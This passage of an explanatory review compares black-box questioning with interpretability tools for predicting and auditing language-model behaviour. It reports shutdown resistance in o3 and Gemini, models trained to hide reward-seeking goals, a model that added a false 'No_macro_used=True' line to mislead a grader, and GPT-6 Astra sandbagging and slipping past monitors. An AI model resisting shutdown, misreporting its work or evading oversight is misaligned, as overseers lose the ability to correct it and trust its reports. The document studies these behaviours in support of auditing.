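More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%).

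These results were good for 2024, but limited. Before the fine-tuning, the models predicted themselves about as well as a baseline that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Even afterwards, they could not beat it on properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts a property of its answer by first working out the answer internally, which it can't do for a whole review. The models' advantage in predicting themselves, compared with being predicted by another model, also disappeared on whether they would change an answer under pressure from the user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

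Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real and what causes it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that language models model themselves better than other models model them, but doubts that this involves any awareness of their own processing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models without special training. Their judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), two small models learned to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, but a model trained on data about the other predicted the other's behaviour just as well. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that did find an advantage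 on a similar task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the evidence as mixed.

The most relevant test of predicting a chatbot's general behaviour is in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar measured 12 models on nine evaluations of things like flattery, bias and cheating on tasks, each with many conditions. The flattery evaluation, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and each condition is a different school subject. They then asked the models to predict the rate for each condition and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

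| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, also shown its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI systems in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, with the questions | 0.35 |
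| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI systems in general (0.24 against 0.28, a difference small enough to be chance). Its forecasts about itself were also more flattering, and understated harmful behaviour relative to its forecasts about a generic system. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves.

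The method in the last row uses more information than the others because it requires running other models on the same tests. Its accuracy also varies widely between tests. Other models' behaviour predicted cheating on tasks with a correlation of 0.89, but it was useless for one test of whether models follow company policy while using tools (−0.09), where each model behaved differently. In such cases, a researcher needs information about the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar found that self-forecasts added a little information beyond the average of other models when the model could see the exact questions.

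This is consistent with the results of Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict a property of one short answer. A model doesn't compute a rate across hundreds of situations when it answers any one of them, so it may have no internal value for that rate to report.

Follow-up questions can reveal a lot about an answer the model has already given. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) asks the model questions such as whether it can explain its answer, and records the probability it gives to "yes". A classifier trained on these probabilities predicts whether the original answer was correct, often at least as well as methods that read the model's activations. However, activations can be read before the model answers. According to *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), probes can detect from the input alone that a model is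 about to refuse a question or give in to a jailbreak, though they are less accurate for long outputs.

### Adding one internal tool at a time

A comparison between internal tools and a model's past answers can mislead if it doesn't also test asking the model directly. An auditor might study a model's activations and discover that it approves risky requests whenever nobody is logging them. If asking the model would have revealed this, the auditor's success doesn't show that the activations were needed. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for a white-box gain that prompting alone would have produced.

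To control for this, the researchers trained the models to explain themselves in different ways. A third learned only to answer yes or no. Another third also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to give a confident but false reason, taken from a second decision tree that shared no fields with the real one. To get an explanation, the researchers began the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model continue.

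GPT-5.1 received the same ten examples every time, either alone, with the model's stated reasons, or with the output of one internal tool run on those ten inputs. The scores below are average percentages of correct predictions. Each column covers 240 models, and most scores have a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
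|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree vote, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, no language model | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

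Gradients measure how much each part of the input affects the model's decision, and relevance patching is a modified version of the same calculation. The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the tokens they would predict if the model stopped there. Circuit tracing maps which internal features influence one another between input and answer.

The middle column shows the confounder's effect. Asking the model improves accuracy over examples alone by 8.8 points, more than the 6.4 points from relevance patching. Without that comparison, relevance patching would look like a clear win for examining the model's internals. When the explanations are false, asking slightly lowers accuracy, while relevance patching still improves it. Most real explanations presumably fall between these extremes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own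 answers help other models predict the explaining models' behaviour, compared with having no explanation.

SAE latents, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement in any column. Circuit tracing may have failed to help partly because the researchers had to cut each trace to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read it.

Relevance patching also has a smaller lead over the best black-box method, the tree vote, than over GPT-5.1 alone. It beats the tree vote by 2.6 points without explanations and by 0.2 points with false ones. The tree vote relies on knowing what type of rule to look for, which nobody would know about a real model. But its results show that the ten examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them.

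All the methods improve with more examples, and the gaps between them narrow. With only three examples, relevance patching beats examples alone by about 10 points when explanations are absent or false. Internal information is therefore most useful when past answers are scarce.

### How much information does a gain imply?

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let $D$ be the observed examples, $V$ the model's stated explanation, $X$ a new input, $Y$ the model's answer to it, and $W$ the tool's output. An ideal predictor makes the best possible use of whatever it receives. Call its accuracy $A_0$ without the tool's output and $A_1$ with it. The gain then has these limits:

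$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$, which is how much someone can learn about the answer from the tool's output if they already have the examples, the explanation and the new input. For a yes-or-no answer, it is at most about 0.693 nats, the information in a fair coin toss.

The left-hand inequality holds because an ideal predictor can ignore the tool. For the right-hand one, suppose the predictor gives "yes" a probability $p$ before seeing the tool's output and $q$ afterwards. It always chooses the more likely answer, so its expected accuracy is $\tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$ before and $\tfrac12 + |q - \tfrac12|$ after. The gain is therefore at most $|q-p|$. Pinsker's inequality bounds $|q-p|$ by the square root of half the divergence between the two predictions, and that divergence averages $I$. Averaging before taking the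 square root, rather than after, can't lower the bound.

For example, suppose the ten examples make "yes" 60% likely for a certain car, and the tool's output raises this to 80% half the time and lowers it to 40% the other half. The ideal predictor now guesses "yes" in the first case and is right 80% of the time, and guesses "no" in the second and is right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 70%, a gain of 10 points. The tool supplied 0.086 nats, which would have allowed a gain of up to 21 points. If the output had instead moved the probability to 70% or 50%, it would have supplied 0.021 nats, but the gain would have been zero because the best guess would never have changed.

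The formula also works backwards. In the models without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points. For ideal predictors, this would require

$$I \ge 2 \times 0.047^2 \approx 0.0044 \text{ nats}$$

This is less than 1% of the information in a coin toss, so the limit is loose. It is mainly useful when the tool adds no information, because an ideal predictor then gains nothing from it.

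GPT-5.1 is an imperfect predictor, so its gain doesn't prove that the tool added even this much. It might have missed a pattern in the ten examples, and a tool that pointed it to the right field would then help even if a better predictor could have found that field from the examples alone. The tree vote's higher score makes this a real possibility. The absence of a gain is equally hard to interpret, since GPT-5.1 may have misread a useful output.

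Accuracy depends partly on how well the predictor, GPT-5.1, uses the information it is given. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the predictor, at a cost of roughly $600. One of its better ideas was to find one-field rules that fitted the ten examples well, using only fields that relevance patching had ranked highly, and to list these rules in the prompt. GPT-5.1 already had the answers and field values used in this search. After 78 attempts, the best predictor scored 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, and its lead on other scenarios was smaller. More than 45 attempts failed, including several based on SAE latents and attention weights.

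### Why gradients helped

Another measure gives better evidence that gradients contain information about the rules. The researchers scored GPT-5.1 on whether the rule it wrote named the right fields and left out the others. On this F1 score, relevance patching got 78.4% without explanations, the tree vote 68.0% and examples alone 61.6%. These gaps are much larger than the gaps in accuracy. Knowing that price matters isn't enough to predict the answers, because the predictor also needs to know the price at which they change.

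For the gradient method, let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let $e_t$ be the vector for token $t$ before the first layer. The importance of the token is

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

A token's score is large if a slight change to the token would change the decision a lot, and a field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. One model's hidden rule was to buy any used car. For a white used BMW, relevance patching scored the car's condition highest at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82, with brand near the bottom at 1.62.

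In the same model, the active SAE latents included ones labelled "car brands and models" and "describing condition". Both labels fit the description, which mentions the car's brand and condition, but they don't show that the model's output depends on only one of the two.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on five fields in 80 of the car models. They calculated how much of the variation in each method's field scores came from which field was being scored, how much more came from the field's value, and how much more came from whether the hidden rule used the field.

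| Method | Which field | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents, strongest | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, strong here but rare elsewhere | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly reflected the model's general associations with words such as "price" and "colour", regardless of the rule. In a related test on all ten fields, relevance patching separated the fields in the rule from the others with an average AUROC of 0.90, while the SAE scores were no better than chance.

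The SAE results depend partly on labels. A latent counted towards a field only if its label mentioned that field, so a latent that carried the decision but had an unrelated label would not have counted. When Zhong and colleagues ranked latents by gradient, the top ones had labels like "scientific terminology and references" and almost never mentioned cars. The published SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma model, before it had learned any of these rules. They tried to keep the fine-tuned models closer to the original by mixing ordinary text into the training data, but this didn't improve the SAE results.

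Gradients may also have done well partly because the predictor received ten random inputs and couldn't choose its own. If it could, it might change one car's condition from used to new and see whether the answer flipped. A gradient estimates the results of many such small experiments at once. *Pando* doesn't show how much of the gradients' advantage would remain against a predictor that could run these experiments, and Zhong and colleagues name this as a next step.

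The test is also artificial because it uses one model with 2 billion parameters and rules that involve a few clearly labelled fields, whereas a real chatbot's decisions may depend on factors nobody has listed. Zhong and colleagues argue that the test's simplicity makes the failures more worrying, because a tool that can't find a one-field rule about cars is unlikely to do better on something subtle. This seems right for most tools, but less so for SAEs, which might represent a habit learned from billions of words better than a rule added by a short fine-tuning run.

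### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that look inside a model on behaviour learned in ordinary training. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for odd responses and experiment with the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

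The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. A change of at least 50 percentage points counted as yes, and one of at most 15 counted as no. Claude could also consult a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or either of two newer tools that describe activations in plain English.

None of the tools made predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone, in either of the two models tested. This held whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and even after another model optimised the prompts and settings overnight. The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a secret into a model, perhaps because a secret stands out as something absent from the conversation.

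The failure has a similar cause to the one in *Pando*. The tools' descriptions nearly always covered both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they rarely connected the two. Descriptions from one of the English-language tools included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients, the one type of internal information that had helped in *Pando*. They also barred the predictor from editing the model's activations, because that would be close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

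## Do internal tools find hidden behaviour that questioning misses?

Tools that read activations didn't help Claude predict everyday behaviour, but they had done better on models with a secret trained into them. Such tools should be useful for finding secrets, because a model's activations must at some point contain the information it acts on, even when it hides that information by giving misleading answers.

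Researchers test this with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a concealed goal, habit or piece of knowledge, and usually to deny having it. Investigators who don't know the secret then try to find it with different tools. Because the first group knows the secret, it can measure how often investigators find it with each tool. The baseline is an investigator who can only talk to the model.

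In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training graded answers, and to conceal this objective. Four human teams then played a game in which they tried to find the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer, so later studies use language models as investigators.

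### Three models with secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another receives a base64-encoded instruction alongside the user's question, such as to reply in three sentences, and follows it without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

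A smaller language model acted as the auditor. In each trial, it received the kind of secret to look for, a single exchange with the audited model, and the output of one tool. It had one guess when the secret was the word or the gender, and five when it was the instruction.

The white-box tools included the logit lens and SAEs. Too many latents were active to show the auditor all of them, so the researchers ranked each latent $i$ by

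$$\text{score}_i = \bar z_i \,\log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the latent's average value on the chosen tokens, and $d_i$ is the fraction of tokens in ordinary text on which it is active. A latent with an average value of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 13.8. One with an average of 4 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 2.8. The formula gives frequently active latents lower scores because they probably reflect something common to most text.

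The most successful black-box tools had the model either continue a reply that the researchers had begun or write the user's next message. Fine-tuning had taught the model to keep its secret when answering as the assistant, but this habit was weaker in other contexts.

On ordinary requests, the logit lens and SAEs significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, compared with reading the exchange alone. When the researchers ran the same tools on the original models, which had never learned the secrets, the tools didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was the original Llama model, which could already decode some base64. The improvement therefore came from something the models learned in fine-tuning.

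The results were different when the auditor's exchange was a direct request for the secret.

| Secret | Black-box continuation | White-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than the exchange alone, but worse than continuation |
| User's gender | Over 90% success | Better than the exchange alone, but worse than continuation |
| Secret word | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |

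A 90% success rate is more impressive for the instruction than for the gender, because random guessing gets the gender right half the time. Continuation worked noticeably better on the secret word when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, because fine-tuning had mainly suppressed the English token.

Cywiński and colleagues attribute the white-box tools' weaker results to how models refuse. A model can decline to answer without using its secret, in which case its activations may not contain the secret. Investigators should therefore read activations while the model does a task that depends on the secret, but the model's answers on those tasks often reveal the secret too.

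The white-box tools did better in an earlier draft, for which the researchers had fine-tuned the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The models' activations were always biased towards the secret, which made these tools unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. Other tests of this type may have the same flaw, because a short, narrow fine-tuning run can leave traces that a habit learned in ordinary training would not.

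The auditor's investigation was also unusually short. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets through a longer conversation, without any special method.

### An investigator that chooses its own questions

AuditBench allows longer conversations. To build it, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, either by having it imitate discreet answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. There are four combinations of these methods for each behaviour, which makes 56 models.

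The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model being tested and set its instructions, and in most runs it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
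|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator starts, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs, runs them all and passes on the results. Without the helper, the continuation tools were no better than chat, largely because the investigator hardly used them. The investigator never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

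The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on chats and given the same milder training, the rate changed by less than a point. With the stricter training, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on chat-trained models.

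Internal tools should be most valuable on the models that confess least, but on those models they were a hindrance. This may be partly because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models with the milder training. The black-box tools have a similar weakness, since continuing raw text suits a model that learned its behaviour from raw text. On the hardest models, which were trained on chats and strictly penalised for confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

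### Why good clues didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues first developed the tools by checking whether the tools' output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed this check didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

For example, some models had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE output included a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a good clue if you already know about the faked solutions. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for them.

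Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so investigators wasted time on false leads. The records of automated conversations were also distracting. Investigators who read them asked the model about a third as many questions of their own.

SAEs did help in one case. Chat alone exposed a document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, the investigator succeeded in 8, after latents about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 using either of two black-box tools with a helper. Without those two black-box results, the SAE result would look like strong evidence for reading activations. This is an example of what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder.

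None of the white-box tools helped the investigator with a model that gave people from Anthropic only positive feedback. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked there, and the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles all used activations from 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts related to Anthropic, the activations may have contained no trace of the bias.

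Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect careful tool design to matter less as investigators improve.

### A puzzle solved by rewriting the instructions

Outside auditing games, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so investigators have to test their explanations some other way. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models resisted being shut down. The models were solving simple maths problems, one at a time, when they learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of a survival drive.

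Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the behaviour with a similar test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Although they specialise in looking inside models, they began by reading what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it reasoned. The model was trying to finish the maths problems, as the user had also asked, and often wrote that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle. They then changed the instructions and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

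| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned of a shutdown and told to allow it | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even attempts to save work. The three perfect scores are more informative, because the threat of deletion should have brought the resistance back if a wish to survive had caused it. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The clarified instructions also eliminated the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 episodes each.

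This explanation needed no activations. It didn't require trusting Gemini's account of its own reasoning either, because the changed instructions tested that account independently.

Critics replied that a model can obey a clear instruction and still have recognised that being shut down would stop it reaching its goal. On this view, the instruction merely outweighed that reasoning, and a model with stronger goals might disobey. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and they don't expect their wording to work everywhere. They claim only that the test is poor evidence for such a preference, because the model's response to unclear instructions has a much larger effect on the result.

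Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that those instructions worked less well than theirs. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several models sometimes resisted, and the clarity of the instructions affected how often they did. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Unclear priorities don't obviously explain this, because models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight. Changing the prompt showed which instructions mattered, but not how the models weighed them against each other.

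### When the model's reasoning is unreliable

Rajamanoharan and Nanda got their hypothesis from Gemini's written reasoning. Investigators will lose this source of ideas if models stop writing down the considerations that drive their behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

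These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and saw no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. But the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* shows that results on the standard evaluations declined too, so the problem isn't limited to models told to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

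Astra is a looped transformer, so it can pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and do more of its work without writing text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety researchers who fear that competitors will take this further, until their models' reasoning is completely opaque.

Models' untrustworthy reasoning is a good reason to develop white-box tools, but it isn't evidence that the existing ones work. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients helped when models gave false reasons or none, but SAEs didn't. In AuditBench, stricter training against confession made white-box tools less useful. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust to deception, but that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to replace them.

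Some black-box methods also don't depend on the model's honesty. Rewriting the instructions reveals what affects a model's behaviour, whatever the model says about it. Continuation tools work because they don't ask the model for an honest answer. Deliberate underperformance may be harder for black-box methods to catch, because a model that fails on purpose can look exactly like one that lacks the ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify such models. Detecting deliberate underperformance is the most urgent use for internal tools, because Astra succeeded in hiding its own.

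### Turning activations into text

Some newer white-box tools describe activations in ordinary language, so an investigator doesn't have to interpret a list of latents. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained the question-answering models that AuditBench used. Training these models requires examples with known answers, such as which text surrounds an activation.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, needs no such answers once it has learned a starting style from text summaries. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words. Another, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

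$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2$$

This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports explained variances of 0.6 to 0.8.

NLAs were used to audit Claude models before release. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script although its instructions forbade them, and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The model gave no reason in its written output. The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

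Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an automated investigator examining the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. The investigator found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than the baseline investigators did. It could do this without the model's training data, which earlier automated investigators had needed. This is the most favourable of these auditing results for internal tools, although it concerns a single model with a planted objective.

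The paper's other numerical tests are weaker evidence that NLAs reveal anything hidden. They measure, for example, whether a description mentions the user's occupation when the text implies it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably score highly on all of them.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) compares questioning a model directly with using descriptions of its activations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions evidently contained information missing from Qwen's direct answers.

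But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than either when it read the text. An auditor with access to a stronger model would therefore have learned more without the NLA, but this option isn't available when the model under audit is the strongest one. It is also not entirely clear where the extra information came from, because the verbaliser's early training used descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A closer baseline would be a copy of Qwen trained on the same descriptions but shown the text instead of the activations.

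### Fluent descriptions and false ones

A tool that reads activations may be recovering the text and then drawing ordinary conclusions from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. In an experiment by Bazzani and Mossing, a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of a passage, without a description, reached an explained variance of 0.64. A version of the NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the passage. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description has captured the model's thinking.

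NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about a dynasty, they may name one of its kings whom the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about a passage against its text, but they have no text to check claims about what a model believes.

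The training objective does little to prevent these errors, because it rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another even if they contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by comparing the true description of an activation with false ones. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It won only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself that contained one, two or four false claims, where chance is 50%.

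More training can make these tools less reliable in some respects. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard NLA training makes descriptions better for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on a model's activations can leave an activation oracle unable to detect particular concepts, including the secret it is supposed to find.

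For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that, even before the user mentioned vodka, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language. The NLA helped them find the cause, but someone who knew only that the model answered English messages in Russian might have thought to run the same search.

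## Where have internal methods beaten the cheap alternatives?

SAEs have done best when researchers used them to suggest explanations that nobody had thought of, which is also how Anthropic used its NLAs. Most tests of detection and steering start from a concept that people can already name, such as harmful requests or baseball. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why SAEs lost to simpler methods on those tests. Anyone who can name a concept can label examples of it for a linear probe or ask for it in a prompt, and prompting won in AxBench. These methods don't help a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline but has no candidate explanations, whereas an SAE's dictionary provides a list of candidates.

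Mistakes also do less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a researcher uses an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. The researcher can then test it without the SAE by having a language model mark every headline that mentions surprise. A latent that misses a third of these headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis.

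This distinction doesn't explain some failures. SAEs rarely helped in AuditBench or *Pando*, where the investigator did not know which behaviour or rule to look for, although gradients did help in *Pando*. Unlike these tasks, the more successful studies usually had hundreds or thousands of texts that were sorted into groups or paired with an outcome. With so much data, simple statistics can pick the few relevant latents out of a large dictionary.

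### Hypotheses about labelled text

The best evidence for the argument comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025), which has the same lead researchers as the paper that makes the argument. Its method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as speeches in the US Congress and each speaker's party.

An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train a small SAE on these vectors. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave only 20 latents in use. For each of these latents, GPT-4o compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

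The regression chooses latents that predict the outcome, but the description might not match the latent. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let $Z$ be 1 if a text activates the latent and 0 otherwise, let $\hat Z$ be 1 if the text fits the description, and let $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. They measure how well the latent separates the outcomes by

$$S(Z) = \left|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

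and define $S(\hat Z)$ in the same way. Then

$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description.

For example, suppose headlines that activate a latent beat a rival headline 62% of the time and other headlines do so 48% of the time, so $S(Z)$ is 0.14. If precision and recall are both 95% and the concept is absent from 90% of headlines, the possible loss is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so the description is guaranteed to separate the outcomes by at least 0.08. If precision and recall are both 85%, the possible loss is 0.17, which exceeds $S(Z)$, so the formula guarantees nothing. The description therefore has to be tested itself, even when the latent predicts the outcome.

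For that test, GPT-4o-mini marked which new texts fitted each description. The researchers put all 20 descriptions into one regression and counted those that significantly predicted the outcome, using a strict threshold to account for the 20 tests. They did this for pairs of news headlines with different click rates, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and the speeches. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses.

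| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

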